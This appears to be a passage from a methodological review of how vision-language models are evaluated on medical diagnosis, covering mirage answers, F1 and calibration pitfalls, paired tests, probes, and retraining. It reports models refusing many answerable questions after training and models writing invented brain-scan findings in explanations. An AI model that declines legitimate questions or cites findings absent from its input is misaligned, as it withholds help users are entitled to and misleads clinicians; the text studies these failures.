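The drawback is that models also decline when the image is correct. Across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% (range 3.5% to 25.0%). In the run with the lowest mirage rate, 0.029 for InternVL3-8B, the model refused 44.3% of the questions that came with the correct image, and its accuracy on all such questions fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A low mirage rate alone is a poor measure of success because a model that always declined would have a rate of zero. Ahmed and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff after training by making the model less likely to decline. In one run on development data, this reduced false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 0.060 to 0.103.

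In further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 0.447 to 0.964. Much of this increase may come from the answer format, because the training answers were very short and instructing the untrained model to answer directly raised its rate to 0.899. Adding black images to the training data eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate on wrong images above 0.9. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images helped little, with a rate of 0.773. The overall rate fell to 0.061 only when the training data included examples of declining to answer for each kind of unsuitable image.

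This pattern fits the claim that models have no learned response to unsuitable images, but it gives less support to the argument about the size of the penalty. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a loss comparing the correct image with wrong ones would exclude models that ignore images, but when they trained with that loss, mirages stayed near their original level. The matching step they used instead raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 0.450 to 0.726 when they applied it without the examples of declining. Direct practice at declining did reduce mirages, but a model can learn to recognise a black or out-of-place picture without relying more on the content of the correct image.

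## How to read a change in score

When F1 rises after a change to the prompt, the model may have become better at distinguishing ill people from healthy ones, or it may just be answering "ill" more often. The two are hard to tell apart from the score, as shown by the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gained the most from the MRI phrase in the brain-scan study.

### One model's answers as counts

Vu and Balloccu published each model's precision and recall, along with the size of each group. Multiplying recall by 701, the number of depressed patients in FOR2107, gives the number of patients the model correctly labelled depressed. Dividing that number by precision gives the total it labelled depressed, and subtracting the correct labels from that total gives the false alarms. The counts below are calculated from the published tables, so some may be off by one or two. C1 is the record alone, C2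 adds the MRI phrase, C4 adds the patient's scan and brain volumes, and C5 replaces that scan with an unrelated picture.

| Condition | Labelled depressed | Correctly | Wrongly | Accuracy (%) | F1, depressed group | F1, healthy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 63.7 | 0.153 | 0.769 |
| C2 | 499 | 437 | 62 | 81.6 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| C4 | 937 | 592 | 345 | 74.4 | 0.723 | 0.762 |
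| C5 | 845 | 563 | 282 | 76.3 | 0.728 | 0.790 |

Suppose the model has one fixed ranking of all 1,772 people, from most to least likely to be depressed. Labelling the top 58 as depressed could give the counts for C1, the top 499 those for C2, the top 845 those for C5 and the top 937 those for C4. On this assumption, 86% of the people added between C1 and C2 are depressed, compared with 36% of those added between C2 and C5, 32% of those added between C5 and C4, and 13% of everyone left. A sensible ranking would produce a decline like this. The phrase could therefore have raised F1 from 0.153 to 0.728 by moving the cut-off, without improving the ranking.

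The totals don't identify individual people, so they can't show whether this happened. But the phrase is the same in every C2 prompt, so it gives no information about which patients are depressed. It could improve the ranking only by changing how the model uses the written record.

Adding or swapping content can change many of the model's answers while barely changing F1. C2, C4 and C5 have almost the same F1, but at least 438 people, a quarter of the cohort, received a different label in C4 than in C2. The model found 155 more depressed patients in C4 but also made 283 more false alarms, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in F1. Between C4 and C5, at least 92 labels changed.

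F1 also depends on which group the tester treats as the target. For the healthy group, C4 scores slightly below C1, so the full imaging condition appears no better than the written record. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures against two criteria. The first is that a measure's expected value is best when the model gives the correct probabilities. The second is that it either measures only statistical performance or properly accounts for how serious different errors are. F1 was the only measure that failed both, partly because it ignores true negatives, here the healthy people whom the model labels healthy.

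They recommend reporting a measure such as net benefit, which subtracts false alarms, weighted by their relative harm, from correct detections. If a false alarm is as bad as missing a patient, C2 is the best of the four conditions, with 375 net detections against 247 in C4. If missing a patient is four times as bad, C4 is the best with about 506, and C2's 422 is lower than the 433 from labelling everyone depressed.

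### What a constant answer scores

Random labelling at the true rate of depression is too easy a baseline to beat. If a share p of the people are ill and a classifier labels a share q of them ill at random, its precision is p and its recall is q, so

F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

When labels are assigned at random, F1 rises with q, the share of people labelled positive. On FOR2107, labelling 5% of people depressed at random gives an F1 of 0.09, labelling 40% gives 0.40, and labelling everyone gives 0.567. On OASIS-3, always answering "decline" gives 0.534. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has the same F1 in C2, where its recall is 1.000 and its accuracy is 36.5%, the share of participants with cognitive decline.

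A model can also have a lower F1 than the constant answer and still be much more useful. On FOR2107, six of the twelve models score below the constant answer's F1 of 0.567 when given only the written records. One of them, InternVL3.5-14B, has an F1 of 0.559 but an accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 39.6% for always answering "depressed".

Ministral-3-3B's result on OASIS-3 shows that a gain in F1 can be misleading. The MRI phrase raised the model's F1 from 0.504 to 0.541, while its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 54.0%. The published precision and recall imply that the model found about 170 more people with cognitive decline but also produced about 405 more false positives.

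### Separating the threshold from discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, treats a yes-or-no answer as a comparison between some amount of evidence and a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models that have to decide whether to act. H is the hit rate, which is the same as recall, and FA is the share of healthy people labelled ill. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity d′ and criterion c are then

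d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates the two groups better, and a higher c means that it needs more evidence before answering "ill". The counts for Qwen2.5-VL-3B give these values:

| Condition | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8.3 | 0.0 | about 1.9 | about 2.3 |
| C2 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| C4 | 84.5 | 32.2 | 1.48 | −0.28 |
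| C5 | 80.3 | 26.3 | 1.49 | −0.11 |

The values for C1 are rough because there were no false alarms, which makes z(FA) infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the counts, and the result depends heavily on that half case. Still, the estimates are what we would expect if the phrase had lowered the threshold without changing discrimination. For a d′ of 1.9 and groups of these sizes, accuracy is highest when c is about 0.2. The baseline threshold was far stricter than that, so lowering it raised accuracy considerably.

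Swapping the scan for an unrelated picture changed d′ by 0.01 and c by 0.17. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a VLM that assesses damaged buildings, counts a change as a pure criterion shift if c moves by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10. By this rule, the swap made the model more reluctant to answer "depressed" without affecting how well it separated the groups.

The fall in d′ between C2 and C4 is harder to interpret. The formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among ill people as among healthy ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory without this assumption. If the evidence varies more among ill people, moving the threshold alone can change d′, so the single ranking described above remains possible.

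The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids the assumption. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill person higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. Calculating the area requires each person's score, which Vu and Balloccu extracted for four models, but they did not report the area. If the area was as high in C1 as in C2, the phrase did not improve the ranking.

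Other experiments show that the threshold can move separately from sensitivity. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold by adjusting models' internal activations, and then trained models to reproduce the shift. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in models that had been too ready to act. The MRI phrase had a similar pattern, with the largest gains in models that had labelled almost nobody depressed.

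A sentence in the prompt can also shift a model's criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons while leaving sensitivity roughly unchanged. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so the criterion had no room to move. A stated base rate is a good reason to change one's threshold, but an announcement that appears in every patient's prompt is not.

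### Label probabilities and calibration

To get a score for each person, Vu and Balloccu compared the probabilities that a model gives to two possible next tokens. After the fixed opening of each answer, the model writes either "Major", for major depressive disorder, or "Control". For a record x in condition c, the score is

P̂(depressed | x, c) = P(Major | x, c) / [P(Major | x, c) + P(Control | x, c)]

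If "Major" has a probability of 0.06 and "Control" 0.14, the score is 0.30. The score measures the model's preference between the two labels and excludes the probability of other tokens. The model answers "depressed" when the score is above 0.5.

In all four models examined, the MRI phrase raised the average score of both depressed patients and healthy controls. Any rise is in the wrong direction for a healthy person, so Vu and Balloccu conclude that better discrimination cannot be the only cause. It could still be a partial cause if depressed patients' scores rose more than controls' scores, by enough to improve the ranking.

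Calibration also improved. The last column gives the share of the drop in expected calibration error (ECE) from C1 to C4 that had already occurred in C2, before the model received an image.

| Model | ECE, C1 | ECE, C2 | ECE, C4 | Brier, C1 | Brier, C2 | Brier, C4 | Share of ECE fall by C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.376 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.370 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 96% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.361 | 0.199 | 0.183 | 0.354 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 91% |
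| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.382 | 0.289 | 0.265 | 0.371 | 0.283 | 0.264 | 79% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.204 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.204 | 113% |

A share above 100% means that adding the scan and volumes made calibration slightly worse again.

A shifted threshold can improve calibration when a model's scores start out too low. In C1, Qwen2.5-VL-3B labelled 1,714 people healthy, but 643 (38%) of them were depressed. Its ECE of 0.376 is about what a model would get if it gave all those answers with nearly full confidence. Almost any change that raised its scores for depression would have brought them closer to the true rate.

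Suppose the phrase adds 2 to every person's log-odds, the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. A score of 0.05 becomes 0.28, and a score of 0.20 becomes 0.65. The second person now counts as depressed, and the average score is higher, but the order of the two people is the same. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit new data. Recalibrating a model for ovarian tumours improved its calibration but could not improve its discrimination, because the adjustment preserves the order of the patients.

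Calibration also needs a baseline. A forecast that gives everyone in FOR2107 a 39.6% chance of depression has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.239, but it doesn't distinguish people who are depressed from those who aren't. All four models have worse Brier scores than this in C1. Ministral-3-3B's score of 0.219 in C2 is only slightly better, and InternVL3.5-4B's is worse in all three conditions.

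### Changes in log-odds within each group

With a score for each person, a tester can calculate how far each person's log-odds move and average the shifts separately for ill and healthy people. If both groups move up by 2, the change has the same effect as lowering the threshold, and the groups are no further apart. If ill people move up by 2.5 and healthy people by 1.5, the average of the two shifts is still 2, but the gap between the groups has grown by 1.

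The size of the gap between groups can mislead if the overall scale changes. Doubling every person's log-odds doubles the gap without changing anyone's rank. The scale does vary between models. *Represented but misread* found that log-odds varied much more among texts of the same class in models with further training than in base models. The area under the ROC curve is worth reporting alongside the shifts because such stretching doesn't affect it.

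The comparison requires both positive and negative cases. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) measured how removing or altering an image changed a model's support for "yes" on 149 questions whose correct answer is yes. Support fell in every case, and fell most when the image was removed. This could mean that the model had lost evidence about the picture, or that it had become less inclined to answer "yes" to anything. Questions whose correct answer is no would help distinguish these explanations. Vu and Balloccu left the same gap when they replaced the MRI phrase with 27 other preambles and measured how each one changed the probability of depression, because all 15 participants in that test were depressed.

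Log-odds can also show the direction of an effect that is too weak to be visible in the model's answers. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues kept the radiology report in the prompt, flips did not follow the finding's label. But where the replacement X-ray had a different label, the log-odds moved towards that label by 0.35 on average, compared with 1.44 without the report, so the model still responded slightly to the finding.

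### Comparing answers record by record

Every condition uses the same records, so conditions can be compared record by record. McNemar's test compares two conditions using only the records that the model answers correctly in exactly one of them. Let b be the number answered correctly only in the first condition, and c the number answered correctly only in the second. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) defines the exact p-value as the probability of a split at least as uneven as b to c if each of the b + c records were equally likely to fall on either side.

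Published totals are not enough for this test. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 34 more records correct in C5 than in C4, but anywhere from 92 to 874 records could have changed between right and wrong. The p-value is below 0.001 if 92 changed and about 0.26 if 874 did, so the totals can't establish whether the wrong picture improved accuracy.

A tester can apply the same test to the labels by counting the records labeled "depressed" in only one of the conditions. The model gave 92 fewer "depressed" labels in C5. Even if 874 labels changed, the p-value would be about 0.002. Replacing the scan therefore changed how often the model answered "depressed", although F1 hardly changed.

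*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found a similar mismatch in 13 VLMs that labelled sentences as figurative or literal. The models were told to judge the sentence alone. Adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with human annotators was the same with either image or no image.

Some changes in score are only noise, which a repeated run can measure. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the model Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 of the same 18 in a second run with the same prompt, but it gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of them. For continuous outcomes such as log-odds, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces McNemar's test. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) used it to compare two ways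 of describing the same text and image to a model.

Vu and Balloccu report no paired test. They approximated their 95% intervals by simulating new samples from the published scores and group sizes. This method doesn't account for which patients changed labels, so the intervals are probably wider than necessary. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) has a similar limit. It kept 5,000 outcomes per condition but did not link them across conditions, which ruled out McNemar's test. Storing an identifier with every answer would have made that test possible.

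Records can also depend on each other. The trials of Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues share X-rays and patients, so they contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated trials would. The researchers therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole patients. *MIRAGE* describes no paired tests or intervals in its methods. It compared silent omission with the guess prompt on the same questions, so McNemar's test would have suited that comparison well.

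### Evidence that a change had no effect

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that an image doesn't matter, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this argument about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. To support such a claim, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would regard as negligible, then show that the true difference is smaller. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests, one against each end of this margin. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for comparing two image classifiers, which requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie within 3 percentage points of zero.

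*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses the method to test whether swapping the stored memory of systems that control robots changes their results more than a matched control does. The estimated difference was 1.03 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.34 to 4.41, which is within the preset margin of 7.5 points. The swap could still have had an effect of several points, but a larger one is unlikely.

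Neither Vu and Balloccu nor Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues set an equivalence margin, and Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues explicitly decline to claim equivalence. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on FOR2107, a margin of 0.05 chosen in advance would have supported equivalence in F1 between C4 and C5, because the interval for the difference lies within that margin. It would not have supported the claim that the picture had no effect, since at least 92 labels changed. Testing that claim requires a margin for how far the share of answers that change between C4 and C5 exceeds the share that change when the same prompt is repeated.

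### Many models and many prompts

Testing twelve models on two cohorts gives 24 comparisons between C1 and C2. If the phrase had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 71%. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It remains valid when the tests are related, as they are here because all the models received the same records. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* used it across 40 tests and marked which comparisons the researchers had planned before collecting the data.

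Vu and Balloccu did not correct for multiple comparisons, and Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues describe their analyses of individual findings as exploratory and uncorrected. Correction would make no difference to the largest effects in the brain-scan study. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy gain of 17.9 points on FOR2107 is more than ten standard errors from zero, even under the most cautious assumption about the pairing. Under the same assumption, GLM-4.1V-9B's gain of 4.1 points has a p-value of about 0.012 and would not be significant after Holm's correction across the 24 comparisons.

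Each extra wording of the announcement adds a comparison, and reporting only the wording with the largest effect would exaggerate the effect. A tester can choose the wording using one set of records and measure its effect on another, or report the range of effects across all wordings. OASIS-3 served partly as a second set for the MRI phrase, and the median gain there was much smaller.

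## Explanations, internal activity and retraining as further evidence

The comparisons so far use a model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to them. A tester can also study the model's explanations and, if its weights are open, examine its internal activity or train it further. Vu and Balloccu did all three with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

### One psychologist's ratings of 48 explanations

A clinical psychologist rated 48 explanations that the model wrote for FOR2107 participants. The model wrote half of them from the record alone (C1) and half from the record plus the MRI phrase, the scan and the brain volumes (C4). The ratings run from 1 to 4 in half-point steps, and each row of the table gives the average rating of 12 explanations.

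| Condition and class | Faithfulness | Clinical accuracy and safety | Diagnostic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, control | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| C1, depressed | 2.08 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| C4, control | 2.79 | 2.63 | 2.96 |
| C4, depressed | 2.83 | 2.46 | 2.83 |

Vu and Balloccu count scores of 3 and above as acceptable, though this cutoff has not been clinically validated. No group's average reached it. Explanations from C4 scored higher on every criterion but still contained clinical details that the psychologist could not verify from the input.

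One rater and 12 explanations per group are enough to show that unsupported details occur, but not to estimate how often or to show that another psychologist would agree. A half-point change in one explanation's score would account for the difference in faithfulness between the two C4 groups. The difference between C4 and C1 is larger, at 0.69 points with the classes combined. The study doesn't report how much the scores varied, but if the standard deviation were 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.2. The choice of explanations is therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference, but the psychologist's own standards could. Explanations that cite brain regions are easy to recognise as coming from C4, and they may seem better informed.

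The clinical accuracy ratings evidently depend on more than the label. The model made no false alarms in C1, so all its "depressed" labels were correct, as were all its labels for healthy people. One of the two C1 groups therefore contains only correct diagnoses, whether the researchers grouped explanations by true or by predicted diagnosis. Yet both C1 groups scored below both C4 groups.

The psychologist did not rate any explanations from C2, which has the MRI phrase but no scan or volumes. The model would have to invent any brain finding it reported in C2, so ratings from that condition would be the most direct evidence of how the phrase affects explanations.

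### Whether an answer follows from the written reasoning

In these ratings, faithfulness means that an explanation adds nothing unverified to the input. Researchers also use the word to mean that an explanation reflects what determined the answer. An explanation could cite only true facts from the record and still omit the MRI phrase that changed the label. In the brain-scan study, the model writes the label before the explanation, so the words of the explanation cannot have influenced the label.

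When a model reasons before it answers, a tester can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance* with two medical VLMs on questions from VQA-RAD. A separate model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body or the presence of a finding, and recorded the answer that the edited text implied. The table shows how often the tested model then gave that answer.

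| How the model received the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med (%) | MedGemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, labelled as evidence | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| As if the model had just written it | 73.5 | 61.6 |

LLaVA-Med's results depended heavily on how the text reached the model. A tester who used only the prompt version would have concluded that the model's reasoning seldom affects its answers.

A model could pass this test without using the image if it invented a finding, wrote it down and based its answer on it. When the researchers replaced the image with a grey rectangle in the prompt version, both models followed the edited text more often. Bhowal and colleagues also cite a study by Moll and colleagues in which text cues changed explanations of chest X-rays more than image cues did.

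### The effect of the MRI phrase on hidden states

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The logit lens is a method that converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Vu and Balloccu applied it to the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and found almost no sign of the diagnostic label before about layer 32. They then took hidden states from the layer just before the label emerged and averaged the change that the MRI phrase produced:

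d = (1/N) Σ [h_C2(x_i) − h_C1(x_i)]

Here h_C1(x_i) is the hidden state for participant i with the record alone, and h_C2(x_i) is the hidden state with the phrase added. The vector d gives the direction in which the phrase moves the hidden state. The researchers calculated a similar vector d_p for each of the other phrases that they tried in place of the MRI phrase, and compared it with d by cosine similarity:

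cos(d_p, d) = (d_p · d) / (‖d_p‖ ‖d‖)

A value of 1 means that two phrases move the hidden state in the same direction, 0 means that the directions are at right angles, and −1 means that they are opposite. Phrases announcing results tended to have higher values than general instructions, and phrases with higher values tended to raise the probability of depression more.

Vu and Balloccu describe this finding as correlational. Any change to a prompt moves the hidden states in some direction, so the existence of a direction is weak evidence about why the label changed. The cosine may also partly measure the outcome, because a hidden state just before the label emerges could already contain a tendency towards "depressed" that the logit lens doesn't detect. Any phrase that increased this tendency, for whatever reason, would then score as similar to the MRI phrase.

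A stronger test would remove the direction from the hidden states in C2 and add it to those in C1. If the direction causes the shift, removing it should move the labels in C2 back towards those in C1, and adding it should move the labels in C1 towards those in C2. Random directions of the same length should have much less effect. Vu and Balloccu leave such experiments to future work.

### Probes for mirages

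A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a model's behaviour from its hidden states. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes to recognise mirages in answers that models gave with the image present. The output alone can't reveal such a mirage, so they compared each answer with the model's response without the image. They labelled the original answer mirage-like if the model still gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if it instead expressed uncertainty or said that it could not answer.

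To keep the topic and wording similar across the two classes, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. If one version of a question led to a mirage-like answer and another to a non-mirage-like one, they paired the two answers, which shared the same image. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes trained on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model and benchmark | Hidden state with image (%) | Change in hidden state when the image is added (%) | Words of the answer only (%) |
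|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 97.4 | 61.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 76.2 | 45.5 |

The hidden states predicted the label better than the words did in every row, though by only 1.3 points for Ovis on MedXpertQA. The much higher figures in the third column are less impressive than they look because those probes compare hidden states from the answers with and without the image, and the researchers defined the labels by comparing the same two answers. A probe could score well just by detecting that the model had declined to answer without the image.

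Ben-Levi and colleagues distinguish textual biases, where the model answers from the wording alone, from spurious images, where it answers from an internal representation of a picture it was never given. Their argument rests on differences between benchmarks. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the questions behind mirage-like answers as needing an image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. In Ovis, the wording of the questions lowered the average log-probability of the correct answer on VQA-RAD but raised it on the other two benchmarks.

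This is indirect evidence for spurious images. If the wording doesn't reveal the answer, a model may fall back on a default such as "no", with or without the X-ray, and the labelling rule could count that as a mirage. Mirages did not become easier to detect when the other two benchmarks were restricted to questions that need an image, although one might expect them to if those questions mostly produced spurious images. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and say that testing it will require interventions.

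### Changing image information inside a model

A probe shows that a classifier can extract information from a hidden state, but the model may not use that information. An intervention tests whether it does by changing the information and checking whether the answer changes. Earlier research had found directions in the early layers of VLMs that encode where an object is in a picture. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) moved hidden states along these directions and checked whether the model's next token changed to the corresponding position. In all ten models, the change had almost no effect in the first eight or so layers and a clear effect only later. A probe could therefore detect an object's position in some layers where changing it barely affected the answer.

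Researchers can also replace a model's hidden states for one input with those from another, a method called activation patching. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of familiar objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Probes recovered the colour about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". The researchers then ran the models on the blue banana, but replaced the hidden states at one layer with those from a picture of a yellow banana. In nine models, this changed 60–84% of the answers from the unusual colour to the usual one. Replacing only the states of the image tokens had most or all of this effect, while replacing only those of the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers.

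The patching is in effect an image swap inside the model, and it shows that the answers depended on what the image tokens encoded. It is weaker evidence for the paper's main claim, that models detect the blue but prior knowledge overrides it. The inserted states came from a picture of a yellow banana, so the answer "yellow" matches both prior knowledge and the new picture.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, kept the picture fixed and changed only the question. A model was shown a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are. The researchers identified a small set of attention heads (2.5–4.8% of the total), components that move information between tokens, and switched them off. This changed the answer to the second question from the usual colour to the one in the picture in 68–96% of cases,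 but changed the answer to the first question in only 0.8–7.5%. These heads were therefore necessary for answering from prior knowledge when it conflicted with the picture.

This design would suit the MRI phrase, because C1 and C2 also differ only in their text. A tester could insert activity from C2 into C1, one component at a time, to find which components raise the probability of "depressed". The tester could then switch those components off in C2.

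The result of an intervention also depends on its timing. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count coloured shapes after reasoning in writing. Cutting off its access to the image lowered accuracy by 16.7 points if it had not yet written any of the relevant colours, but had no effect once it had written enough of them to determine the count. Inserting hidden states from a scene with a different count moved answers towards that count only at the earlier point. A late test could therefore wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need the image, because the model has already copied the relevant content into text.

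Blocking one route can also make a model use another. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that image information can reach the answer directly from the image tokens or through the tokens of the question. Models normally used the direct route to recognise objects, but when the researchers blocked that route, the models could switch to the other and remain accurate. The researchers conclude that ablation can show what a model can do rather than what it normally does. Removing the whole image raises the same problem, since a model that can answer from the text may still use the image when it has one.

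### Training a model not to mention MRI

Vu and Balloccu also tried to train the MRI references out of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They built 17,202 pairs from the twelve models' responses to OASIS-3 records. In each pair, the preferred response came from the text-only condition and had the correct label, while the rejected response mentioned MRI findings, brain volumes or something similar. They then tested the trained model on FOR2107.

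| Condition | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| C1, record alone | 0.153 | 0.459 |
| C2, MRI phrase added | 0.728 | 0.496 |
| C4, phrase, scan and volumes | 0.723 | 0.477 |

After training, the model no longer mentioned MRI findings or brain volumes, and the claim effect fell from 0.575 to 0.037. More than half of that fall came from a rise in the C1 score. All three scores after training were below 0.567, the score a model would get by labelling everyone depressed.

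The higher score in C1 may have nothing to do with MRI. Part of the training rewarded the model for reproducing the preferred responses, which were all correct and included some from much larger models. About half of the pairs concerned people with cognitive decline, so the training could have taught the model to answer "ill" more often. Before training, it had labelled only 3% of FOR2107 participants depressed. Vu and Balloccu published only F1 for the trained model, so a reader can't tell whether it got better at distinguishing ill from healthy participants or only lowered its threshold for answering "ill".

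They offer two explanations for the lower scores in C2 and C4. The first, entanglement, is that the model's high scores and its mentions of MRI come from the same underlying behaviour, so suppressing one suppresses the other. The second, surface suppression, is that the model learned separately to avoid MRI language and its score fell because it lost a useful textual signal, while any deeper mechanism may have survived. But the model writes its label before its explanation, so the absence of MRI terms from the explanation can't by itself have lowered F1. To lower F1, surface suppression would also have to change how the model processes the prompt, for instance by making it disregard the MRI phrase, which makes the two explanations harder to distinguish.

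The training data cannot separate them because mentioning MRI and being wrong went together.

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of MRI | Preferred responses | Few examples |
| Mention of MRI | Few examples | Many rejected responses |

A model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid MRI language, to imitate correct diagnoses, or both. Vu and Balloccu propose a dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations of MRI mention and label correctness, so that mentioning MRI no longer predicts whether the label is correct. A tester could then pair responses with the same label that differ only in whether they mention MRI. If training on such pairs removed the mentions but left the claim effect near 0.575, the mentions and the effect would be separable, as surface suppression implies. If the claim effect also disappeared, entanglement would be more likely.

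The two sparse cells are hard to fill. Sampling many more responses at random would mean giving up the greedy decoding that makes the study reproducible. Editing existing responses, or generating new ones for each cell, would require experts to check a large number of them.

Even the balanced dataset would treat true and false mentions of MRI alike. In C4 the model is given the patient's brain volumes, so an explanation that cites them correctly is faithful to the input. The selection rule still rejects it. A better training target would depend on which data the prompt contains. Ahmed and colleagues used such a target when they trained models to answer if the image was correct and decline if it was not.

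## What these controls can and cannot establish

A model whose diagnosis changes when the prompt falsely announces a scan may still use real scans. To see why, let f(t, c, v) be the model's answer to text t with image v, where c is 1 if the prompt announces an image and 0 if it doesn't, and ∅ stands for no image. A claim effect means that for some records

f(t, 1, ∅) ≠ f(t, 0, ∅)

A model ignores announced images if, for every record and every pair of images v and v′,

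f(t, 1, v) = f(t, 1, v′)

Neither statement implies the other, because the first concerns only inputs without an image and the second only inputs with one. A claim effect shows only that an announcement is enough to change the answer.

### A model that responds to the claim and reads the scan

A hypothetical model adds up its evidence in log-odds. One patient's record contributes −1.5. Telling the model that there is a scan adds 3. The scan itself adds 3 more if it shows a sign of disease and subtracts 3 if it doesn't.

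| Input | Log-odds of illness | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | −1.5 | 0.18 | healthy |
| Record and announcement | +1.5 | 0.82 | ill |
| Record, announcement, scan with the sign | +4.5 | 0.99 | ill |
| Record, announcement, scan without the sign | −1.5 | 0.18 | healthy |

The announcement alone reverses the label, but when a scan is present, the scan determines the label. The probability rises by 0.81 from the first row to the third, and 79% of that rise comes with the announcement. This share is within the 70–80% that Vu and Balloccu attribute to the mention of MRI, so a model could read every scan correctly and still show a share of that size. In log-odds, the announcement accounts for only half of the rise. Its share is larger in probabilities because a probability of 0.82 can rise by at most 0.18.

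Qwen3-VL-32B appears to be a real example of a model that shows a claim effect on one task but can use images on another. On OASIS-3, it labelled about 371 people as declining with the MRI phrase, up from about 217 without it. In the chest X-ray audit, when the X-ray changed, the model's answers tended to change to match the finding. On 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues found that its balanced accuracy was 7.7 points higher than a medical text-only model's (95% interval 5.3 to 10.0). The chest X-ray results don't show that Qwen3-VL-32B can read brain scans, because the tasks differ.

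### When text and image carry the same information

If a patient's record and scan both show that the brain has shrunk, removing the scan may not change the model's answer, even if the model relies on the scan whenever it is available.

Partial information decomposition is a way to describe this. As *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, it divides the information that two sources give about an answer into four parts, none of them negative. Redundant information R is available from either source, U_V comes only from the image, U_L comes only from the text, and synergistic information S is available only from the two together. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives the relations between these parts and mutual information I, the reduction in uncertainty about the answer Y:

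I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

I(V; Y) = R + U_V

I(V; Y | L) = U_V + S

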